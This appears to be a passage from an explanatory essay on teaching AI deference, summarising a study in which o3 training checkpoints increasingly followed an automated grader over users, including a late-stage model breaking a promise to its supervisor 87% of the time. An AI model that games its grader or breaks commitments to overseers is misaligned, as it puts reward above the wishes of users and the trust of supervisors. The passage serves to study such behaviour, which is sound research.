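Like an uncertainty penalty, the Bayesian program reduced its uncertainty to a single output, one recommendation per round. The model trained on those recommendations still learned a belief about the user and used it, because the recommendations changed as the user revealed more. A penalty doesn't change in this way, so it gives a policy no reason to learn such a belief. However, the experiment covered only a few hundred possible sets of tastes, and neither model could ask the user anything.

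Reinforcement learning can also give a policy beliefs about how its work is scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined models saved at different stages of training o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The team tested whether these models did what users and developers want or what the grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards. The two usually coincide, so the team fine-tuned the models on invented documents in which the two differ.

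One copy of a model reads that the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another, while a second copy reads the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader rewards, the model follows the grader over the users. The team tested this method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

Models from later stages of the o3 run followed the grader more. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and developers. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a test in which a model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late-stage model broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completing tasks, and 9% after reading that it rewards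 honesty. For an early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These models were trained without an uncertainty-aware reward, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. But the finding matters for any plan to teach deference by rewarding questions. A policy that learns to ask because it expects a grader to reward questions may stop when it expects the grader to reward something else, even if the user's wishes are still just as unclear. Laidlaw and colleagues' recipe has the same weakness wherever the judge's verdict differs from what the user wanted.
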